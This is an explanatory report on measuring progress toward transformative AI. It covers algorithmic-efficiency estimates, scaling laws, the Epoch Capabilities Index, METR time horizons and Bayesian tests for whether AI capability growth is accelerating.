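# Leading indicators of transformative AI: algorithmic efficiency, synthetic data and the adoption of AI agents

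## What transformative AI is and what an indicator can say about it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. No one knows whether or when it will arrive, so people who have to plan for it look for leading indicators, which are measurable quantities that tend to change before the outcome does. Building permits are an example from economics, since builders apply for them months before a house goes up. In AI, forecasters watch at least three such quantities. The first is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation developers need to reach a fixed level of performance. The second is the quality of synthetic data, which is training material that AI models write, rewrite or select. The third is how widely firms use AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools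 instead of only answering a question.

Definitions of "transformative" AI differ widely in how much they require. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) lists four. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2016 of a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe wrote of long-term effects as profound as those of the industrial revolution, and Dafoe alone wrote of radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. Michael Horowitz required only AI that goes beyond a narrow task but stops short of superintelligence, a standard that the chatbots of 2023 arguably met.

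These definitions differ in how much change they require, and history gives a rough scale for them. Nuclear weapons transformed war and diplomacy but did not transform the rest of the economy in the same way. Electricity spread into every sector, so economists call it a general-purpose technology. The agricultural and industrial revolutions had even broader effects. When Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot average world output over four thousand years, the line turns sharply upward at the industrial revolution, even on a logarithmic axis, and no other single technological change had so broad an effect. AI could therefore spread to every office, as electric light did, without meeting the strict definition.

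### From inputs to the economy

The path from a laboratory to change on that scale has four links:

inputs (compute, algorithms, data) → model capability → use by firms → effects on the economy

Compute here means training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned from the research group Epoch AI in 2025, estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Epoch AI treats compute as the leading input. In its view, the most important algorithms are those that let developers use more compute, and developers can make up for scarce human text by using compute to generate data. But it calls compute's role a key uncertainty, since capability could rise faster than it forecasts if compute turns out not to be the bottleneck.

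The last link is the one people care about, and the slowest to appear. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that general-purpose technologies often raise productivity only after engineers have made some of the early improvements and others have invented complementary technologies. A factory owner who bought an electric motor, for example, still had to rearrange the factory. Growth statistics will therefore confirm transformative AI only after a delay.

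Algorithmic efficiency and synthetic data both come before capability in this chain. They can give early warning, but their link to what comes next is uncertain, because a cheaper way to build last year's model doesn't automatically make next year's model better. Adoption comes mostly after capability. It reflects what agents could already do when firms bought them, but it also depends on prices, habits and law. Adoption also feeds back into capability, because sales of AI pay for the next round of compute and agents inside AI companies do some of the research that goes into the next model.

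Forecasters look to all three indicators for an estimate of how fast AI capability is rising. The rate matters more than any single level because they can project an arrival date from it, once they have decided how capable a transformative system would have to be. That threshold is hard to choose, and none of the three indicators determines it.

### How a model gets its abilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, a program feeds the model trillions of tokens and has it predict each next one. The program compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make the right answer slightly more likely.

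Pre-training improves with scale in a regular way. Each tenfold increase in training compute has brought a steady gain across many tests, and researchers call this relationship a scaling law. Better algorithms multiply the effect. According to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which the careers charity updated in October 2026, developers use about four times as much compute each year and each operation goes about three times as far. Multiplying the two gives effective compute, which on those figures grows twelvefold a year. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the charity's term for a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people.)

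Reinforcement learning comes after pre-training. Developers give the model a problem with a checkable answer, such as one in mathematics, and let it write out its reasoning. If the answer is right, the training program adjusts the parameters to make that kind of reasoning more likely. Before 2023 this hardly worked, because models made mistakes in individual steps too often to reach a right answer. In late 2024 the AI company OpenAI used it to build o1, which scored 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions written for people with doctorates, where GPT-4 had done little better than guessing. Developers can also use the correct solutions as synthetic data for the next model.

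Reinforcement learning at first used a tiny share of training compute, so for a while developers could increase it much faster than total training compute. 80,000 Hours reckons that it now takes up the majority, so it can grow only about as fast as the total. A forecaster who extends the gains of 2024 to 2026 in a straight line is therefore assuming that something else will make up for the slower growth in reinforcement learning.

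To turn such a model into an agent, developers add software that gives it a memory and tools, such as a web browser or a code editor. The agent makes a plan, acts, reads the result and revises the plan, repeating this cycle until it reaches the goal or stops. Errors compound over these steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.9, an agent completes a 20-step task about 12% of the time; with p = 0.99, it does so about 82% of the time. A gain in reliability that looks small on a test of single steps can therefore make an agent useful enough for firms to pay for, so adoption may rise suddenly even when capability has improved only gradually.

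### Two direct measures of capability

Researchers also measure capability directly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. A single benchmark can compare models only within a limited range of ability, because weak models fail every problem and strong ones solve nearly all of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining many benchmarks on one scale. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's overall ECI score to its expected result on that benchmark. Because many models have been tested on several benchmarks, the curves link the old, easy benchmarks to the new, hard ones.

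The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason. Among models without such training, Epoch AI finds a rise of 6 points a year. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the change of pace to April 2024 and found growth 90% faster afterwards. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cites an unofficial estimate of about 161, probably a little high, for Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced the following spring. On OpenAI's own version of the index, progress has run at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The difference between 14 and 16.4 doesn't mean much, because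 the scores are uncertain and Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro alone runs from 151.5 to 158.4, a width equal to half a year of progress.

An ECI point has no everyday meaning. The other measure, the time horizon, does. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025): the length of task, in the time that skilled people need for it, that a model completes at a stated success rate. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out the procedure, METR times people on a collection of tasks, runs each model about eight times on every task, and fits a curve to the successes and failures. Written out, the curve is

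P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives one half. Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h / 4^(1/β), which is always shorter, and a good deal shorter when β is small. In September 2026 the best models stood at over 16 hours on the 50% measure and around three on the 80% measure, according to 80,000 Hours. Both numbers describe the same models. Which one a writer quotes has a large effect on how close automation seems.

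METR's researchers found in 2025 that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Hamza Faisal (2026) gives the main results in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relaying a report by The Information: recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

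The two measures agree reasonably well. Among the models METR had tested, about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The technology writer Ramez Naam repeats this rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles every four months or slightly more. The agreement between the measures is less reassuring than it sounds, because both rely on tasks with answers that a computer can check and would share any error this causes.

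### Why the direct measures are not enough

A benchmark can no longer measure progress once models get near-perfect scores on it. Models reached that point on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems that its makers meant to keep beyond the reach of AI, just over a year after its release. The 80,000 Hours article forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but models had solved almost all of it by September 2026. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explained in 2025 that nobody can forecast how future models will score on benchmarks that don't exist yet.

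Extrapolation also fails for tasks on which models have made no progress, because there is no trend to extend. In its 2025 report, Epoch AI gave the example of proving a substantive new theorem without help. A year later, OpenAI claimed that its best internal model had solved over 100 open mathematical problems.

METR ran into the same problem. In January, METR (2026) reported that only 31 of the 228 tasks in its earlier collection took people eight hours or longer. Estimating a time horizon requires tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes, and by February METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. Timothy Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the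 data put little limit on how high the estimate could go.

The November update raised that ceiling. METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, models will take about eleven months to reach the limit of a test that extends to eight times their current horizon. Timing experts on tasks that last for weeks is also expensive, so the upper end of the scale has to rely more on estimates.

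The open-ended tasks revealed a weakness that the headline number does not reflect. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin had objected to the earlier tasks for related reasons, because a computer scores them automatically, they involve no other agents, and they seldom penalize mistakes. He also thought the sample of people whose times set the scale was too small and too unrepresentative to be relied on so heavily.

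Evidence from real work supports part of this criticism. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If the working week in METR's result is the usual 50% horizon, similar models manage tasks some ten to twenty times longer on the test than on the job. Naam concludes from such gaps that the famous charts mislead. But he also mentions a reason why part of the gap may be an artefact. METR's human times come from generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. The levels on the two scales are therefore not comparable, and it is better to compare growth rates. Naam's more worrying claim is that, at 80% success, the horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than an extension of METR's chart would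 predict.

Better tests would still leave a gap, because companies decide when to publish scores and usually do so when they release a model. In an interview reported in Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, worries that a company could keep a much stronger model to itself while selling products only slightly ahead of its rivals'. She would like companies to publish their highest internal scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Anthropic already had three internal models better than any the public had seen when METR examined the company this autumn (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that speeds up the making of better AI).

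### When a reading should change a belief

Indirect indicators can fill some of these gaps, provided that their readings carry information about the rate of progress. Probability theory has an exact test for this. Take two rival hypotheses, say that capability growth is speeding up and that it is holding steady. The odds are the probability of the first divided by the probability of the second. After a new reading,

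posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds the forecaster gave the first hypothesis against the second before seeing the reading. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the reading is if the first hypothesis is true than if the second is. With even odds and a ratio of 3, for example, the probability of a speed-up rises from 50% to 75%. With a ratio of 1 the probability doesn't change, however striking the reading looks, so an indicator is useful only if the rival hypotheses predict different readings.

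Claude Mythos Preview shows how easily a dramatic result can fail this test. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, the model seemed to make six months of progress in two. Todd listed four possible explanations. The score could have been a fluke. Anthropic could have made an unusually large, one-off increase in training compute. The model could have picked up general skills at long tasks, in which case fast gains would continue. Or AI could have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that a feedback loop had begun. The high score is surprising only under the fluke explanation. The one-off increase and the feedback loop both predict it, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to one, although they imply very different futures. Todd leaned towards either a fluke or the one-off increase in compute.

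Later models could distinguish a one-off increase from a feedback loop, because progress should return to its earlier rate after a one-off increase but stay fast under a feedback loop. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single step at Mythos is a defensible reading of the public models alone, but he argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out. METR, which had access to those models, estimated that Anthropic's index was growing at 1.9 times its earlier rate and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

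The same test applies to adoption figures. Suppose the share of firms with AI agents doubles in a year. This could happen because agents became much more capable, or because firms caught up with agents that already worked in January, even if capability didn't improve at all. To tell these explanations apart, a forecaster needs evidence that would be expected under only one of them, such as firms handing over longer tasks than any agent could finish the year before.

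## How gains in algorithmic efficiency are measured

When developers find a better way to train a model, they can reach an old level of performance with less computation. The efficiency gain is the size of that saving:

efficiency gain = compute needed before ÷ compute needed now, for the same performance

If a model needed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 and a later one gets the same score with 2 × 10²⁴, the gain is 5. Researchers usually express gains as a rate, either as a factor g by which the required compute is divided each year, or as a halving time T, the number of months in which it falls by half. Since g = 2^(12/T), a halving every 16 months is a factor of 1.7 a year, and a halving every 8 months is a factor of 2.8.

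The gain also gives effective compute an exact definition:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a base year

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) estimates the growth in effective compute from 2012 to 2018. The largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, and image-recognition models became about 25 times more efficient to train, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. This figure is how much more compute a team would have needed to reach the abilities of 2018 with the methods of 2012, if it could only build bigger models, collect enough data for them and tune them a little. Anyone who estimates effective compute has to infer how an old method would have performed at a scale no one tried it at.

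Both formulas treat the gain as a single number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it more generally as a function f(C), where the new method with C/f(C) operations performs as well as the old method with C. If f changes with C, the gain depends on the size of the training run, which is one reason published estimates conflict.

### Training to a fixed target

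The most direct method is to train old and new models to the same level of performance and compare how much computation each needs. Hernandez and Brown chose the level of AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the boom in neural networks in 2012. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet reached 79.1% top-5 accuracy, which means that the right label was among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the pictures.

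They took open-source versions of well-known designs from 2012 to 2019 and trained them from scratch with mostly standard settings. For each design they noted how many epochs (passes through the training pictures) it took to match AlexNet. For EfficientNet, the newest design, they relied on figures from its developers. The compute is then a simple product:

compute = operations per picture × pictures per epoch × epochs

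AlexNet used 0.77 billion operations per picture and trained for 90 epochs. EfficientNet-b0 used 0.39 billion and needed 4 epochs. The number of pictures is the same for both, so it cancels out and the gain is (0.77 × 90) / (0.39 × 4) ≈ 44. Most of this gain came from faster learning, since EfficientNet needed about 1/22 as many epochs and about half as many operations per picture.

The trend includes only designs that needed less compute than every earlier one to reach AlexNet's accuracy. GoogLeNet was 4.3 times as efficient as AlexNet, the first version of ShuffleNet 21 times and EfficientNet 44 times. VGG-11 is excluded because it needed about 1.4 times as much compute as AlexNet to reach the same accuracy, although its final accuracy was higher. Over the seven years covered, efficiency doubled every 16 months. Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would have given an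 11-fold gain in the same period.

The result is sensitive to small choices. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 epochs and took the other 28 to gain the last 0.3 points. If its developers had stopped at epoch 62, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one. They also had to change the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Under the standard schedule, many models hit the target at exactly epoch 31, just after the learning rate dropped tenfold. A smoother schedule often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four without meaningfully changing final accuracy.

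Efficiency doubled at a similar rate, every 17 months, when the target was the performance of ResNet-50, a stronger image classifier. Progress was faster in translation from English to French, where the transformer (the design behind today's language models) matched a three-year-old system with 61 times less compute, or nearly four times less per year. Hernandez and Brown had only a handful of such cases and didn't claim that any one rate holds for AI in general.

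A fixed-target comparison can also begin only once some model has reached the target, so it leaves out the progress that made the target reachable. AlexNet may have been an enormous gain over the methods of 2011, but nobody had scaled those methods up far enough to compare. Hernandez and Brown suspected that new capabilities of this kind might improve efficiency by a factor of 100 or more, so they regarded their figure of 44 as an underestimate.

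The method measures catch-up efficiency, the fall in the compute needed to match a level that a frontier model has already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies the idea to language models from 2023 to 2025. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI.) It uses models' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute, with no retraining. The analyst picks a score, lists the models that reach it in order of release, and keeps each one that used less compute than all before it. A straight line through those models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives the factor by which the compute needed for that score falls each year. The analyst repeats this for every fifth point on the index.

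The resulting factors run from 2 to almost 30,000 a year, with a median of 16. An average of the slopes, weighted by the analyst's judgement, gives 57, which the title rounds up to 60. The extreme values come from lines that cover short periods. The figure of almost 30,000 is based on six models released within seven months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions an even more absurd case. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be a gain of 5¹², or 244 million.

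A commenter on the MIRI post objected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 were responsible for the result, because their developers had made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute. The analyst removed both models and recalculated. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so the objection was mostly wrong, although it shows that the median is the safer figure to quote.

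### Adding time to a scaling law

Catch-up efficiency helps predict how soon a small company can copy a big one. To forecast progress at the frontier, researchers use scaling laws to estimate what an old method would have achieved with more compute, which is harder to measure.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, began with a scaling law for text prediction:

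L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and dataset, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from data. The formula doesn't include a model's date, so on its own it predicts the same loss for a model from 2013 and one from 2023 if they have the same number of parameters and training tokens.

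To bring in progress, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow over time:

N_eff = N · e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · e^(d(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ a base year. With a greater than zero, a model from a later year performs as if it had more parameters than it really has. Once a and d are known, the parameters needed for a given loss halve every ln 2 / a years and the data every ln 2 / d years. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two savings multiply and their rates add:

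1/T_compute = 1/T_parameters + 1/T_data

As a made-up example, if the required data halved every 12 months and the required parameters every 28, the required compute would halve every 8.4 months.

The data came from about 200 papers and 25 evaluations that the researchers ran themselves, on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. Of more than 400 models, 231 had the loss, date, parameter count and dataset size that the formula requires. The main analysis used at most three models per paper, because near-copies from one team would have made the result look more certain than it was. The researchers tested around 90 versions of the formula by leaving out each observation in turn and predicting it from the rest. Their preferred version explained about 91% of the variation in the left-out observations. It omitted E, because the data were too noisy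 to estimate E precisely and dropping it barely changed the result.

They found that the required compute halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3, and people usually round it to three. Pooling the ten best versions of the formula gave 7.8 months, but with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had already applied the same approach to computer vision in 2022, and found that efficiency rose by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of 2.5. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses their result.

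Small differences in the estimated rate of progress become large over a decade. Ho and colleagues calculated that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2014 and 2023, while physical compute had grown about a millionfold, so effective compute had grown 22 billion-fold. That efficiency gain implies that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 7.5 months. With their preferred halving time of 8.4 months, the gain would be about 7,400-fold. They also warned that no two models in their data directly showed a gain of even 10,000-fold.

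Researchers can isolate the effect of a single invention by adding a term to the formula. Ho and colleagues added one for the transformer and estimated that switching to that design was equivalent to increasing compute about 7-fold, with an interval from 3 to 46. That equals nearly two years of progress at the average pace.

The main difficulty with the method is that algorithms improved at the same time as budgets grew, so the data don't clearly show how much each contributed to better models. The formula also can't separate better algorithms from better training data, and it covers only pre-training, which leaves out reinforcement learning.

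### From benchmark scores to efficiency

A measure based on benchmarks can include some of what happens after pre-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place all the models on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method but different units. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, scores 2.65. The best score on this scale rises by about 0.55 a year.

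The researchers assumed that capability C depends on training compute F in a simple way:

C = k · ln(F) + b

Here k is the return on compute, so a tenfold increase in F raises C by 2.3 × k. The term b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. A model with a higher b needs less compute to reach the same capability.

To estimate k, the researchers looked at families of models that a developer had trained with the same recipe at different sizes, such as Meta's Llama models. Algorithms and data stay the same within a family, so differences in capability should come from compute alone, and the slope of C against ln(F) gives k. This separates the effect of compute from that of algorithms, even though algorithms and budgets improved together. The researchers then calculated b = C − k · ln(F) for frontier models and measured Δb, the amount b rises in a year.

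To turn Δb into an efficiency gain, take two models with the same capability, one year apart:

k · ln(F₁) + b₁ = k · ln(F₂) + b₂, and therefore F₁/F₂ = e^(Δb/k)

For the first Llama family, k is 0.18 and Δb is 0.30, which gives e^(0.30/0.18) = 5.3. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of about 5 a year, with a 95% interval from 2 to 10.

Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it have large effects. If Δb stays at 0.30, lowering k by a tenth, to 0.162, raises the yearly factor by a fifth, to 6.4. Lowering k to 0.12 raises the factor to 12. The real effect is larger because a lower k also raises Δb. If compute explains less of the rise in capability, better algorithms have to explain more. The Llama 3.1 family shows both effects, with a k of 0.12, a Δb of 0.40 and a yearly factor of about 20. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of this family but had no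 good reason to exclude it.

Averaging over the three Llama families gives k = 0.168, Δb = 0.297 and a factor of about 6 a year. The factor ranges from 1 to 50 across families. Each family has four models, so k, and therefore the headline figure, depends on twelve models from one company.

The same data can produce quite different answers depending on the method. Fitting one line through all models, whatever their recipe, gives k = 0.22 and a factor of only 2.7. This is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, and a single line credits compute with some of the gain from algorithms. A regression that estimates the effects of compute and time together gives a factor of 20. The researchers also tried a fixed-target comparison much like MIRI's, which they trusted less than their main method. It gave factors from 2 to 400, with a median of about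 10.

### The estimates side by side

Epoch AI reviewed the literature in 2026. The review's author, who had worked on several of these estimates, put the overall gain at around 10 times a year including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, but warned that they might give a different number on another day. The review also lists a 2025 estimate by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, and a wider interval for the 2024 scaling-law result, based on updated data. For post-training alone, it lists a factor of 3 from Anthropic, which the company calls an informal estimate and doesn't explain.

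| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019, fixed target | 1.7 | none |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, in Epoch AI's model | Image recognition, scaling law with time | 2.5 | 1.8–6.0 (80%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction, 2012–2023, scaling law with time | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 (95%); 1.5–64 with updated data |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, in Epoch AI's review | Mostly pre-training, statistical model | 3 | 2–40 (95%) |
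| Ho and colleagues (2025), Llama average | Benchmark scores | 6 | 1–50 (range across families) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), one line through all models | Benchmark scores | 2.7 | 1.1–6.5 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), regression on compute and time | Benchmark scores | 20 | 7–40 (95%) |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 (median) to 60 (weighted) | 2–200 (80%), around an overall guess of 20 |
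| Epoch AI, best guess | All training, including post-training | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |

Every estimate of the yearly factor is above one, and most are above two, so it is fairly safe to say that required compute falls several-fold a year. Whether the factor is 3 or 10 is unsettled. Effective compute would grow twelvefold a year with the threefold gain that 80,000 Hours used, but fortyfold with Epoch AI's best guess.

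A higher factor would mean that better algorithms and data produced more of the rise in capability and compute produced less. It wouldn't change the size of the rise, which researchers measure separately. This split matters most if companies run short of money, chips or electricity. If training compute stopped growing, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year on the Llama average, a little over half the recent pace. Ho and colleagues put the plausible range for that figure at 0.1 to 0.5, so progress could slow severely or hardly at all.

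### What an acceleration would look like

A large yearly factor indicates fast progress, but efficiency gains accelerate the growth of capability only if the factor itself increases. In the equation C = k · ln(F) + b, a yearly factor of g adds k · ln(g) to capability every year. If g is always 20, capability rises in a straight line, though a steeper one than if g were always 3. A forecaster who extends the existing trend in capability has already included these constant gains.

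The rise in the table from 1.7 in the first row to as much as 60 near the end is not reliable evidence of acceleration, because the tasks, methods and sets of models also changed from one estimate to the next. Any of these changes can affect the result more than a real acceleration would. A fair test for acceleration would apply the same method to two periods.

Two such comparisons exist, and neither shows a clear speed-up. Ho and colleagues (2024) tested whether the rate of progress changed at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was always somewhat faster after the cut-off, but the difference was large only for 2017. They found no strong evidence of a drastic acceleration, although their data were too sparse to rule out a modest one. The MIRI post repeats its calculation using only models from July 2024 onwards. The median factor was 17, compared with 16 for the full sample,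 and the weighted average was 71, compared with 57. This is a weak test because the full sample includes the later models, but a doubling of the pace in logarithmic terms should have shown up.

Comparing two periods has another advantage, which is that k matters less. The capability equation can be rearranged to

ln(g) = (yearly rise in C) / k − (yearly rise in ln F)

If compute grows at the same pace in both periods, a faster rise in capability means g has risen, whatever the value of k. If compute growth has also sped up, whether g has risen depends on k. So it mattered that METR was confident that compute growth did not explain the speed-up at Anthropic.

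To test how early their method could warn of an acceleration, Ho and colleagues (2025) simulated a sudden doubling in the rate of capability growth. With realistic amounts of noise, the method took two to three months to detect the change. But in simulations without any acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. Even if the method never missed a real doubling, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of only 1 / 0.38, or about 2.6, which would raise a forecaster's probability of a doubling from 50% to 72%.

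A single high reading is also weak evidence of acceleration because it may reflect a one-off invention. Epoch AI's review puts the gain from the first reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some benchmarks. A gain of that size could lift the yearly factor from 3 to 30 for one year and then leave it at 3 again. Stronger evidence would be a factor that keeps rising under the same method, say from 3 to 5 to 8 in successive years, while compute grows no faster than before. A slowdown would be easier to recognize. Hernandez and Brown suggested that gains of only twofold every five years, or 1.15 a year, would show that algorithmic progress had slowed.

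## Why estimates of algorithmic efficiency disagree

Small samples explain part of the spread in the table, but researchers have also used the same name for different measurements. Agreement between estimates can therefore be misleading too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) opens with three figures that seem to confirm one another: a halving time of about 8 months for training compute; a guess of 4 times a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; and an estimate of 3 times a year that other researchers derived from the prices of AI services. The first figure concerns training a model and the third concerns running one, and the costs of the two may fall at different speeds.

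### Gains that grow with compute

The scaling-law study of 2024 attributed a 22,000-fold reduction in compute to better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the inventions responsible. They began with ablations, experiments that swap one part of a modern design for its older counterpart and measure how much worse the model performs. They used a tiny transformer with 3.6 million parameters, retrained it at several learning rates after each swap, and compared how much compute the original and altered versions needed to reach the same loss.

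Most parts had little effect. A newer way of encoding word order improved efficiency by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input, improved it by a factor of 1.17. Moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range gave the largest of these gains, a factor of 1.87. Changing the learning-rate schedule affected efficiency by less than 5%.

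Multiplying the individual factors also overstates the total. Based on the individual results, reverting four improvements at once should have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but it reduced it by a factor of only 1.33. Multiplication also predicted that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced, but the measured figure was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare the effect to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T because the parts around it don't fit.

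Some improvements were too hard to test on such small models, so the researchers took figures from other papers: a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of their parameters for each token, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. These brought the total to 76, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

They found a likely explanation when they trained both designs at a range of sizes. For each design they fitted the curve

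L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is training compute, A is a constant and 1.9 is the loss that no model can avoid on their text. The exponent α says how quickly a design improves as compute grows. It came out at 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives

efficiency gain ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

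with C as the LSTM's compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. If the two exponents were equal, the gain would be the same at every scale, as most published estimates assume. A transformer with older components had an exponent of 0.089, so nearly all of the improvement in slope arrived with the original transformer.

The total gain from all the inventions is only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring in ten years. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the researchers take as a 2023 budget, the extrapolated total is 3,360-fold. The move from the LSTM to the transformer contributes a factor of 352, and the inventions whose value doesn't depend on scale contribute a factor of 2.6. The remaining factor of 3.7 comes from a change in how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020 researchers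 at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models, but DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study showed that data should grow roughly in proportion to model size. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 3.7-fold gain from the Chinchilla formula, without training any models to measure it.

The transformer and the Chinchilla rule together account for 88% of the total efficiency gain on a logarithmic scale. The total is 2.1 times a year, compared with 2.8 in the study this analysis set out to explain. Over the whole period, the two estimates differ by a factor of 6.5, which better data or errors in the exponents might explain.

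This finding means that an efficiency trend depends on the baseline used to measure it. If a company trained a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year without changing the recipe, its efficiency would grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stay at twice that of an ordinary transformer. A forecaster who used the LSTM baseline would report steady algorithmic progress even though the company's algorithms had not changed.

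Measured efficiency gains therefore partly reflect compute growth, and a forecaster who treats the two as independent evidence counts some of that growth twice. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the size of the effect using figures from an earlier version of the paper. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold for developers whose compute budgets followed the historical trend, doubling about every 7 months. For a developer who never used more than 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Even the smaller gain comes almost entirely from the switch to transformers.

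If compute stopped growing, the yearly gain in efficiency would therefore shrink. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only if there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, even if automated research suddenly produced much better algorithms, they would have little effect until developers had the compute for larger training runs.

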